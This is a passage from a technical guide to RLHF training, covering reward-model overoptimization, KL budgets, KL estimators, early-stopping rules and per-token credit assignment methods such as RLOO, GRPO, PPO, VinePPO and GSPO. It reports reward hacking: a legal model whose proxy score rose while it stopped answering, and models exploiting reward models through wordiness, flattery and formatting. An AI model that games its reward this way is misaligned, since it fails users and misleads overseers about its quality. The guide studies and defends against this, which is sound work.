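| Filtered fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, during training | Discards most samples | Simple and stable training |
| Policy gradient | Yes | Yes, during training | Harder to tune | Large changes to the policy |
| DPO | Yes | No | Gets no feedback on the policy's new outputs | A good fixed set of pairs and limited computing power |

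### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first extensive measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to measure the true result.

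They described the gain in gold score using d, the square root of the KL divergence:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- RL: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty weight. For best-of-n, the gain at first grows roughly in proportion to d, so quadrupling a small KL divergence about doubles the gain. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The formula came from data up to n = 1,000 and correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

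Random error in the proxy can explain why the true gain is smaller than predicted, but it cannot easily explain why the true reward falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting an output that scores 2 points above average then gives an expected true gain of 1 point, so a higher score still means a better output on average. The fall requires errors that get worse as optimization proceeds. Gao and colleagues suggest that the policy moves to outputs unlike the reward model's training data, where a feature such as length no longer indicates quality.

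Several of their findings affect how a developer should set a limit:

- RL used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a safe budget for one method does not carry over to the other.
- A policy with 6 billion parameters had its best gold score at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion.
- Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.
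- A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending training early.

Gao and colleagues warned that the last result might depend on their training settings. Later work also suggests that how a developer limits drift can matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that reducing the penalty weight during training gave a better trade-off between KL and gold reward than keeping it fixed. Periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy did better still. Each replacement resets the penalty to zero, so a developer who does this should also track divergence from the original model.

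More recent reward models still show a gap between proxy and gold scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) applied best-of-n with up to 405 samples, a KL divergence of about 5 nats. Of the three reward models tested, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave its selected responses the highest scores, but the gold model scored those responses lowest.

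### How the KL budget depends on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

The smaller of K and log M limits the achievable gain. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the reference model cannot increase the gain, because the data contain too little information about which responses are better.

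Their theoretical model treats the true reward of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses is suitable for any given prompt, so p roughly represents how far comparisons collected for one prompt help with another. They prove that no method of using the comparisons can achieve a gain above

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

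The proof derives a separate limit from each budget.

**The KL limit.** A standard inequality implies that a policy within K nats of the reference model can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive number t. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

**The data limit.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM on average suit the prompt. The labels provide no information about other responses, so choosing one outside the comparisons gives only the average reward in expectation. The best possible result is therefore the largest of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution, and its expected gain over the average is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

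If pM is 1,000, the data limit is 3.9σ. Doubling the data raises it to only 4.1σ.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a policy that comes close to these limits. They select about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which takes at most M comparisons and produces a full ranking. The policy draws about e^K of the suitable responses at random and returns the highest-ranked one, which is best-of-n with n = e^K. It uses at most K nats and gains about σ√(2K), until there are no more ranked responses to draw. For large budgets, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. The gain grows at the same rate when the labels contain random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

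For the experiments, a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. Proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach on 128 new prompts, trying values of n up to 8,192. They then fitted a + b·f(M) to the peaks, with four choices of f. These are the results for the smallest proxy with error-free labels:

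| Form of f(M) | R² of the fit |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

R² is the share of variation a formula explains. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker. For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, √(log M) predicted the results significantly better. For the smallest proxy, the difference was not significant, and log M fitted slightly better when a third of the labels contained errors. The results were similar with exponential tilting, which reweights a large pool of samples by the exponential of their scores to approximate the ideal KL-penalized policy.

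The practical rule is to increase the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons adds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, to the budget, and ten times as many adds 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, the KL is about log n − 1 when n is large, so n can double when the number of comparisons doubles. If n = 64 works best in held-out tests with 10,000 comparisons, then n = 128 is a reasonable value to try with 20,000.

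The rule gives the change in the budget but not its starting level, because nobody knows p for a real task. A developer has to find the best setting once by experiment. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies, and the increments may differ for RL, which uses KL less efficiently than selection does. They added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and did not test the effect of collecting more comparisons on the same prompts.

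The theory also does not explain why true reward falls after its peak. The proofs assume a proxy equal to the expected true reward given the data, and optimizing such a proxy never makes the expected result worse. Optimizing this ideal proxy beyond about log M nats would bring no benefit, whereas optimizing a real reward model that far can lower the true reward because the model has systematic errors.

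### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) give an extreme example of a score diverging from quality. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on yes-or-no legal questions, using a hand-written reward formula that counted citations, legal terms and words. The formula did not depend on whether the answer was correct, so it was a much poorer proxy for quality than a learned reward model would normally be.

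The proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while the true reward stayed near zero. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the model stopped giving answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

The formula rewarded responses of up to about 308 words, but training and testing both cut responses off at 256 tokens, which is fewer than 308 words. The model had instructions to put its answer last, so as responses grew to fill the limit, many probably ended before the answer. The model may also have learned to avoid answering, and Sahoo and Shenk could not separate the two explanations without testing it at a higher limit. They used only one training run.

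The true reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. On the test questions, it averaged 0.10 before training (50% correct minus 40% wrong) and about 0.03 afterwards (7.2% minus 3.7%). A developer who watched only this average would have seen a small change while the model became almost useless. The problem is obvious from the share of responses with an answer, which fell from 90% to about 11%.

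The fixes in this case are simple. The prompt can require the answer first, and the reward for length can stop well below the token limit. Sahoo and Shenk also propose a penalty for giving no answer and a reward for correctness that is large enough to outweigh the style score. They estimate that the correctness reward would need a weight above about 2 for a short correct answer to compete with the long responses that the model learned to write.

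### Estimating the KL divergence in practice

A KL budget is useful only if the developer can measure the divergence. The exact value requires a sum over every possible sequence, so training software estimates it from the policy's own samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimators. For each token, let ρ = π_ref/π, the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The estimators are

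- K1 = −log ρ
- K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

The estimate for the sequence is the sum of the values for its tokens. Suppose the policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, while K3 is 0.19 and 0.09. Both average 0.14, the true divergence. K3 is attractive for monitoring because it is never negative and usually varies less between samples.

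An estimator with the correct average can still give the wrong gradient. The policy affects the average divergence both through the estimator's value for each sequence and through how often it samples that sequence. The full gradient therefore has two parts:

∇E[K̂] = E[∇K̂] + E[K̂ · ∇log π(y|x)]

where K̂ is the estimate for a whole sequence. If the developer subtracts the estimate from the reward, the software treats it as a fixed number and computes only the second part. If the developer adds it to the loss, the software computes only the first.

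With K1, the first part averages to zero because K1's gradient is ∇log π and the probabilities of all sequences must sum to one. Putting K1 in the reward therefore gives the full gradient, while putting it in the loss adds only noise. K3 doesn't give the intended gradient in either place. In the loss, it instead reduces each token's forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π).

| Estimator | Placement | Average effect of the penalty | Result in training |
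|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Reduces the reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | None | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 | Reward | Includes an unintended extra term | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Reduces the forward KL of each token | Stable |

Shah and colleagues obtained these results by training two language models on math problems with a verifier. K1 in the reward gave the best accuracy. For one model with β = 0.05, it scored 6% higher on math tests and 19% higher on science tests, in relative terms, than K3 in the loss. For the other model, the gains were 16% and 4%. They did not test a learned reward model, but the argument about gradients applies to any source of reward. The argument does require samples from the current policy. With samples from an older version, none of the four arrangements gives the exact gradient.

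Some software reports the average KL per token and some reports the total per sequence, so the unit also needs checking. Sahoo and Shenk logged a KL of only 0.007 after 45 steps, when accuracy on 84 held-out questions had fallen from 50% to 33%. A KL of 0.007 nats per sequence can change the probability of a correct answer by at most 6 percentage points, so the logged number is probably a per-token average, although with so few questions some of the drop could be chance. At about 140 tokens per response, a per-token average of 0.007 would be roughly 1 nat per sequence.

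### Warning signs and a stopping rule

A rising reward is expected during training, so it cannot show whether the policy is still improving. The training loss is no better. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between a DPO model's loss and its win rate, or between its win rate and its accuracy on the preference pairs. More useful warning signs are:

- The reward keeps rising while a separate measure of quality levels off or falls.
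- Responses grow steadily longer, especially when many reach the token limit.
- Fewer responses contain a usable answer, a valid route or a valid molecule.
- Responses become more flattering, more heavily formatted or more repetitive. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe wordiness, flattery and formatting as common ways to exploit a reward model.
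- The correlation between the reward and true quality, measured on recent samples, falls toward zero.

The separate measure must not depend on the same features as the reward. Sahoo and Shenk designed a warning score for responses that merely looked authoritative, but it depended mainly on length, which the reward also encouraged. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the warning score could no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts, and tests of safety and calibration. If human judgments are too expensive, a stronger reward model can score a sample of the outputs. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* does this for 10% of its training samples.

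*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping training when the score on a held-out evaluation falls twice in a row, and keeping the checkpoint that scored best. In simulated training runs, this rule caught 99% of those that overoptimized and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss leveled off caught 38% and wrongly stopped 25%. Stopping at a fixed point ended about two-thirds of the healthy runs too early.

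These figures are probably optimistic, because each simulated run that overoptimized had a clear peak followed by a decline, and real evaluations can be noisier. If quality is constant and the errors are independent, any three consecutive evaluations have a one-in-six chance of being in declining order. The rule will therefore soon stop a run that has leveled off, which does little harm, but it could also stop one that is improving slowly. Larger evaluation sets reduce this risk. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.2 percentage points with 500 prompts and 1.1 with 2,000.

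A practical version of the rule is:

1. Set aside two groups of prompts that play no part in training.
2. Evaluate the policy on the first group at least every 5% to 10% of the planned run, using the same prompts each time.
3. Save a checkpoint at each evaluation.
4. Stop after two consecutive declines, or as soon as the share of usable outputs drops sharply.
5. Take the checkpoint with the best result and measure it again on the second group, because the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high.

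Frequent evaluation is important because the rule takes effect only after two declines. In the simulation, evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating every 30% saved less than 1%.

Early stopping can also work better than a KL penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward exploitation to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter language model. The resulting model did better in GPT-4's comparisons than one trained with a KL penalty, which restricts the policy throughout training.

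After stopping, a developer can collect new comparisons on the best checkpoint's outputs, retrain the reward model and continue training. A rough estimate from Gao and colleagues' formula for RL is that covering the distance to the original peak in two rounds instead of one would increase the gain by about 70%, assuming the formula's constants stayed the same in each round. They did not test this prediction.

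## Assigning credit: one score for the sequence or a value for each token

Policy-gradient training has to turn one score for a response into an update for each of its tokens. Sequence-level RL gives every token in the response the same advantage. Token-level RL estimates how much each token changed the expected score. With accurate estimates, both produce the same update on average, but they differ in how noisy the update is, which errors can distort it, and how much compute it takes.

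### The policy gradient for a whole sequence

For a single prompt x, the expected reward is

J = Σ_y π(y|x) · R(x, y)

where the sum covers every possible response y, and R is the score minus the KL penalty. Training needs the gradient ∇J, the direction of parameter change that raises J fastest. The sum has far too many terms to compute, but four steps turn it into an average over sampled responses:

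1. Treat each response's reward as fixed, so that only the probabilities change: ∇J = Σ_y R(x, y) · ∇π(y|x). The KL penalty also changes with the policy, but with the K1 estimator this effect averages to zero.
2. Replace ∇π with π · ∇log π, which is the same quantity. The sum becomes an average over the policy's own samples: ∇J = E[R(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x)].
3. Write the log-probability of the response as the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.
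4. Subtract a baseline b from the reward. This leaves the average unchanged, because E[b · ∇log π(y|x)] = b · ∇Σ_y π(y|x) = b · ∇1 = 0.

The result is the REINFORCE estimator, which dates from 1992:

∇J = E[(R(x, y) − b) · Σ_t ∇log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})]

In a single response, this formula gives credit to the wrong tokens. If "The museum opens at nine" is correct, "The" gets the same advantage as "nine". These errors cancel over many responses. When the choice of token doesn't affect the reward, the average of R − b is the same whichever token the policy picks. Since the average of ∇log π over the policy's choices is zero, the token's expected contribution is also zero. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average equals the true gradient.

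The baseline affects only the noise in the gradient estimate. If all scores lie between 100 and 101, an update without a baseline multiplies every token's gradient by about 100, and the useful differences of at most 1 are hard to detect. A good baseline is close to the average reward for the prompt.

### Baselines from a group of responses

A developer can estimate that average by sampling several responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response with the average of the others:

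A_i = R_i − (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} R_j

where k is the number of responses. The baseline for a response does not depend on that response, so the estimator stays unbiased. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also points out that RLOO needs no additional network in memory.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from 2024, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a verifier accepts one of four responses:

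| Calculation | Advantage of the correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Group mean only | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Group mean and standard deviation (GRPO) | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) note in *VinePPO* that GRPO's baseline introduces bias because it includes the response's own reward. The bias from the mean is harmless because it multiplies every RLOO advantage by (k − 1)/k, here three quarters, which a higher learning rate can offset.

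Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. It gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. It can also magnify meaningless differences between a learned reward model's scores. For example, scores of 3.02, 3.01, 3.00 and 2.99 become advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

### A value for each token

Token-level RL estimates the value of every prefix, which is the average final reward if the policy continues from that point. V_0 is the value of the prompt alone, and V_t is the value after t tokens. A second network, called the value network or critic, learns to predict these values from the rewards of sampled responses.

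The temporal-difference (TD) error measures how much a token changed the prediction:

δ_t = r_t + γV_t − V_{t−1}

Here r_t is the reward for token t, which is zero until the last token, and γ is the discount factor, usually 1 for text. V_t is zero for the last token because no reward remains after it. If a model has a 60% chance of giving the right opening time until it writes "nine", and is then certain to be correct, "nine" has a TD error of +0.4 and every other token has a TD error of zero.

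Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) combines a token's TD error with those of later tokens:

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantage relies on the value network's estimates. At λ = 0, the advantage is the token's own TD error. At λ = 1, with no discount, the later values cancel and leave R − V_{t−1}, the final reward minus the value just before the token.

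PPO uses these advantages in its clipped update, which maximizes the average of

min(w_t · A_t, clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t)

where w_t is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when it was sampled, and clip keeps w_t within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20% more likely.

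With exact values and no discount, the token advantages add up to a simple total:

Σ_t (r_t + V_t − V_{t−1}) = R − V_0

When the token advantages are summed, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the final reward minus the initial value, R − V_0, remains. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to compare the two approaches. GRPO averages over the T tokens of a response, so without its standard-deviation step each token in effect receives an equal share, (R − V_0)/T. Exact token advantages distribute the same total according to each token's effect. Because the intermediate terms cancel for any values, the identity cannot be used to check whether an estimated split among tokens is right.

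### One deciding token among 100

A small example shows the size of the noise. A generator writes 100 independent tokens, each 0 or 1 with probability 0.5. The reward is 1 if the 50th token is 1 and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is 0.5. Each token has one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of choosing 1, so the gradient of its log-probability is +0.5 if the token was 1 and −0.5 if it was 0.

| 50th token | Advantage for all tokens | Gradient for the 50th token | Gradient for each other token |
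|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 | +0.25 if it was 1, −0.25 if it was 0 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 × −0.5 = +0.25 | −0.25 if it was 1, +0.25 if it was 0 |

The deciding token's gradient is always +0.25, which is also its true gradient. Each of the other 99 tokens gets +0.25 or −0.25 at random. The squared size of the signal is 0.25² = 0.0625, and the squared size of the noise is 99 times that, or 6.19. Averaging over n responses divides the squared noise by n, so it takes 99 responses for the noise to fall to the size of the signal.

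The noise also uses up the KL budget. For a small step, each token's KL divergence grows with the square of its parameter change, so about 99% of the divergence from a one-response update comes from changes to irrelevant tokens.

Exact token advantages remove the noise. The value stays at 0.5 for the first 49 tokens, moves to 1 or 0 at the 50th, and does not change again. The 50th token has an advantage of ±0.5 and a gradient of +0.25, as before. Every other token has an advantage of zero.

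A poor value estimate introduces bias instead. Suppose the value network wrongly predicts 0.7 when the seventh token is 1 and 0.3 when it is 0, until the 50th token determines the reward. At λ = 0, the seventh token has an advantage of ±0.2 and a gradient of +0.1 in every response. Training will push this irrelevant token toward 1, and more samples won't correct the bias. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the bias of GAE with no discount at twice the value network's largest error.

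Setting λ = 1 removes this bias, because the advantage then depends only on the final reward and a value computed before the token was chosen. But it also brings back much of the noise. Even with exact values, the 49 tokens before the deciding one get random gradients, so the noise ratio is 49 to 1.

The noise is smaller in real text than in this example because most tokens are nearly certain. If each of the other 99 tokens had one choice with 99% probability, the ratio for sequence-level training would fall from 99:1 to about 4:1.

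### Short responses with a learned reward model

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that pretraining makes the noise manageable in just this way. They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters to summarize posts and hold conversations, using learned reward models. GPT-4 then compared the outputs with reference responses from the datasets. These are the win rates, in percent:

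| Method | Summaries | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level gradient, learned values, λ = 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The middle two rows are the best test of credit assignment, and they differ by only 0.3 to 3 points. Estimating a value for each prefix therefore brought no benefit. RLOO's larger lead comes partly from drawing more responses per prompt. PPO's low score on Llama probably has other causes too, since its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO.

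Ahmadian and colleagues also varied λ within PPO. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ was lowered to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, so relying more on the value network made training worse. Removing PPO's clipping, which had affected less than 5% of the loss, did no harm. These results helped make simpler methods popular, and Yang and colleagues report that methods without a value network now dominate. But the replies were short, and Ahmadian and colleagues did not test whether the learned reward still matched true quality late in training.

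### Learned values against sampled continuations

Kazemnejad and colleagues asked whether PPO's value network fails because token-level credit is unhelpful or because the network's estimates are poor. Their method, VinePPO, replaces the network with direct measurement:

1. Sample a response and divide it into reasoning steps, for instance at line breaks.
2. From the start of each step, sample nine new continuations and average their rewards. This average is the value of the prefix.
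3. Give every token in a step the same advantage, the value after the step minus the value before it.
4. Run the ordinary PPO update on the original response. The continuations serve only to estimate values.

In one example, the model has to find the lowest or highest point of a parabola. The two steps that complete the square receive advantages of 0.2 and 0.5, and the other six receive zero. The total of 0.7 implies that at the start the model had about a 30% chance of solving the problem.

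The VinePPO experiments used models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, trained on math problems with a verifier for the final answer. For the larger model, 256 continuations from each prefix gave an approximate true value. PPO's value network came within 0.05 of this value at most 65% of the time, while VinePPO's estimates did so 70% to 90% of the time. Another test recorded which of five possible next steps, sampled from the same point, each method valued most highly. For most of training, the value network picked the best step about as often as chance.

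A standard measure of the value network's quality did not reveal the problem. The network explained 70% to 90% of the variation in true values, but it could do so largely by predicting higher values for easier problems, without distinguishing good steps from bad ones on the same problem. Its errors also grew toward the end of a solution, where the text is less like its training data.

VinePPO's high accuracy figure probably comes from prefixes that almost always lead to success or almost always to failure. An average of nine 0/1 rewards is a multiple of 1/9, so when the true value is 0.5, the nearest possible estimates are 0.44 and 0.56, and both count as wrong. The estimates are noisy at uncertain points, and in another of the published examples two routine steps in a correct solution received −0.3 and +0.4.

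Even so, VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models, and by a wider margin on harder problems. Each training step took longer, at 380 seconds for VinePPO and 80 for PPO with the smaller model, and 583 and 312 with the larger one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the total time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger. It also reached higher accuracy at the same KL divergence, as one would expect if it changed fewer irrelevant tokens.

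These times compare VinePPO only with PPO. GRPO or RLOO might have gained as much by spending the extra computation on larger groups. In the 100-token example, nine continuations from every prefix would leave a noise ratio of 11 to 1. Averaging the ordinary gradient over nine complete responses gives the same ratio with about a fiftieth of the tokens. VinePPO probably compares better on real problems, because it needs only one value per step and many prefixes have values near 0 or 1, which nine samples estimate accurately.

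Li and colleagues' OPPO avoids the extra generation when the correct answer is known. It computes each token's probability with and without the answer in the prompt, then multiplies the current odds of success by the ratio of the two. Suppose a token is three times as likely with the answer in the prompt. An estimated 50% chance of success then rises to 75%, which gives the token an advantage of 0.25. A 98% chance rises only to 99.3%, for an advantage of 0.013.

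OPPO scored up to 6.0 points higher than competing methods on one math competition and 5.2 on another, and its lead grew with the length of the response. The calculation is approximate because it uses the model's ordinary probabilities in place of its probabilities on failed attempts, and the error in the total credit also grew with length. OPPO also forces every token's advantage to share the sign of the final outcome, so it cannot reward a good step in a failed response.

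### Reusing a batch for several updates

The policy gradient is derived for samples drawn from the current policy. Large training runs often split one batch of responses into several parts and update the policy after each part, so the later parts come from an outdated policy. An importance ratio corrects for this by weighting each sample by its current probability divided by its probability when sampled. For a whole response, this ratio is the product of the token ratios, which reaches about 21,000 if each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely.

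PPO and GRPO avoid the product by weighting each token by its own ratio. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that these separate weights add noise that accumulates over long responses and can make training collapse. Their method, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

s = (π(y|x) / π_old(y|x))^(1/T)

GSPO applies the single weight s to all T tokens and clips the response as a unit. Because s is an average, its limits must be very narrow. Zheng, Liu and colleagues allowed s to range from 0.9997 to 1.0004, compared with 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO's token ratios. In a 1,000-token response with a positive advantage, a single token that becomes 50% more likely raises s to 1.000405. This is above the limit, so GSPO drops the whole response from the update, whereas GRPO would drop only that token.

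GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet it reached higher training reward and better benchmark scores with the same computation. The test model was a mixture of experts, which processes each token with only a few of its many subnetworks (experts). After each update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response changed, which made individual token ratios change sharply. GRPO trained properly on this model only with Routing Replay, which reuses the earlier choice of experts, but GSPO did not need it.

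GSPO still gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it makes training more stable without improving credit assignment. A later paper, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), reports a version of GSPO that keeps the clipping but removes the importance weights. Its learning curves on math problems mostly overlapped with those of the version with weights, which suggests that most of GSPO's benefit comes from the clipping.

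Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), who had earlier introduced GSPO, defend token-level ratios in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* by showing that the token-level objective approximates the sequence-level one when the policy has barely changed. If each token's ratio is 1 + δ_t, the product of the ratios is approximately 1 + Σ_t δ_t. With 1,000 tokens and a ratio of 1.0001 for each, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.100. With ratios of 1.001, the product is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2.

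Zheng, Lin and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts and found that a plain policy gradient with token-level importance weights was the most stable method when every update used fresh samples. They still needed the weights because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities. When they reused batches, they needed both clipping and Routing Replay. The instability therefore seems to come mainly from the gap between the policy that generated the samples and the current one.

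*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) observes that GSPO's single average can also hide large changes to some tokens in a response that stays within the limits. It adds that a response outside the limits is discarded whole, including the tokens that hardly changed. According to *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026), the narrow limits that GSPO often needs can slow learning. As a compromise, *HISPO* (2026) proposes correcting segments of a response separately.

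### Tasks with many turns

In many current applications, a language model takes a series of turns, such as running a search, reading the result and then editing a file. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a solution typically has about 500 tokens for a grade-school math problem and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for a hard competition problem. A task with tools often takes 10 to 100 turns and over 100,000 tokens. If one wrong action at turn 3 ruins such a task, sequence-level RL penalizes dozens of correct later actions as much as the wrong one.

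Hu and colleagues argue that group baselines cause another problem. The group average estimates V_0, the value at the start of the task, but the true value may be very different by a later turn. In plain REINFORCE, this mismatch only adds noise. They show that when token-level training combines a group baseline with PPO's clipped update, the mismatch biases the update and removes the guarantee that each update improves the policy. PPO with a value network keeps this guarantee only if the value estimates are perfect, and Kazemnejad and colleagues' results cast doubt on that assumption.

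Their own method, SeeUPO, treats each turn as one action and updates the turns in reverse order:

1. Sample several complete attempts at each task, and subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward.
2. Update the policy on the last turn of every attempt.
3. Multiply each attempt's advantage by the new probability of its last turn divided by the old one.
4. Update the previous turn with this adjusted advantage, and continue back to the first turn.

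The third step adjusts the credit given to earlier turns to reflect improvements in later ones. If the policy has just become 1.5 times as likely to make good use of a search result, a successful attempt counts 1.5 times as much in training the decision to run the search.

Hu and colleagues trained two models with 14 billion parameters on two benchmarks of tool use, with automatic checks for success and at most 10 turns per attempt. These are the average success rates, in percent:

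| Method | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 15.2 | 30.2 |
| PPO | 42.8 | 39.4 |
| GRPO | 40.9 | 42.4 |
| GSPO | 37.4 | 39.3 |
| SeeUPO | 53.1 | 60.8 |

SeeUPO took about 1.5 times as long per training step as GRPO on the same number of processors. The gain is large, but the comparison with GSPO is unfair because Hu and colleagues set the clipping limit to 0.2 for every method. That is hundreds of times wider than the limits in the GSPO paper, so GSPO ran with almost no clipping.

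The theory explains only part of SeeUPO's success. Updating the turns in their natural order still gave 55.2% on Qwen3-14B, so reverse order accounts for less than a third of the lead over GRPO. Random order gave 42.3%, about the same as GRPO. The convergence proof also does not predict which version works best. A version without advantage scaling meets the proof's conditions but scored 47.1%, while one with GRPO's scaling violates them and scored 60.3%. The proof assumes a separate policy for each turn, but in practice all turns share one network.

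A different approach estimates values at a few points in the task. *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) returns the environment to two intermediate states of each attempt, samples four short continuations from each, and uses the results to train a small value network. Each action's credit is its TD error. Compared with a method that gives every action the same overall advantage, this raised success rates by 2.2 and 2.4 percentage points on two benchmarks and by 4.2 on the one with the longest tasks. Removing the separate credit for each action lowered success rates by 2.5 points on average. The method needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment but only 1.25 times as much training time.

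Averaging the loss over all tokens gives an action of six tokens twice the weight of an equally valuable action of three. Ma and colleagues also corrected this simpler fault by averaging within each action first, so an action's length does not affect its weight.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends on the length of the response, the number of turns and the compute needed for extra samples. Sampling K continuations from each of c evenly spaced points generates about as many tokens as K · c/2 additional complete responses. For a ten-step solution, VinePPO samples nine continuations from each of the nine boundaries between steps, which is equivalent to about 40 more responses. If the solution is 20,000 tokens long, that is about 810,000 tokens. Sampling four continuations from each of two points is equivalent to only four more responses.

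| Task | Extra samples | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|---|
| One turn, up to a few hundred tokens | Any price | RLOO with four to eight responses per prompt |
| One turn, longer reasoning | Expensive | RLOO or GRPO, or OPPO if the answers are known |
| One turn, longer reasoning | Cheap | Sampled continuations at a few step boundaries |
| Ten or more turns | Expensive, or the environment cannot be reset | Updates turn by turn, as in SeeUPO |
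| Ten or more turns | Cheap, and the environment can be reset | Credit for each action from a few restored states |

These boundaries are rough because none of the experiments measured the response length at which one method overtakes another. The evidence for token-level credit on long responses also comes from experiments with verifiers. With a learned reward model, more precise credit could help the policy exploit the model's errors faster, so the checks on true quality matter even more.

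Zhang points out that feeding the earlier text back to the model does not restore files, web pages or anything else outside the text. Restarting a multi-turn task from the middle requires restoring these too. Otherwise, the continuations measure the value of a different situation.

Training should use fresh samples when possible, whatever the sequence length. If it must reuse a batch for several updates, those updates need clipping, and a mixture-of-experts model also needs GSPO or Routing Replay. Before relying on a learned value network, a developer can repeat Kazemnejad and colleagues' ranking test on a few hundred prefixes. If the network picks the best of five next steps only about 20% of the time, RLOO needs fewer computing resources and is probably no worse.

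## When denser rewards help on long sequences

Value estimates divide a terminal score among the tokens that led to it. A developer can instead change the reward so that the policy earns part of it at intermediate steps. Step rewards can make training less noisy, and some kinds can teach a policy even when none of its attempts succeed. They can also change which behavior scores best.

### Learning step rewards from totals

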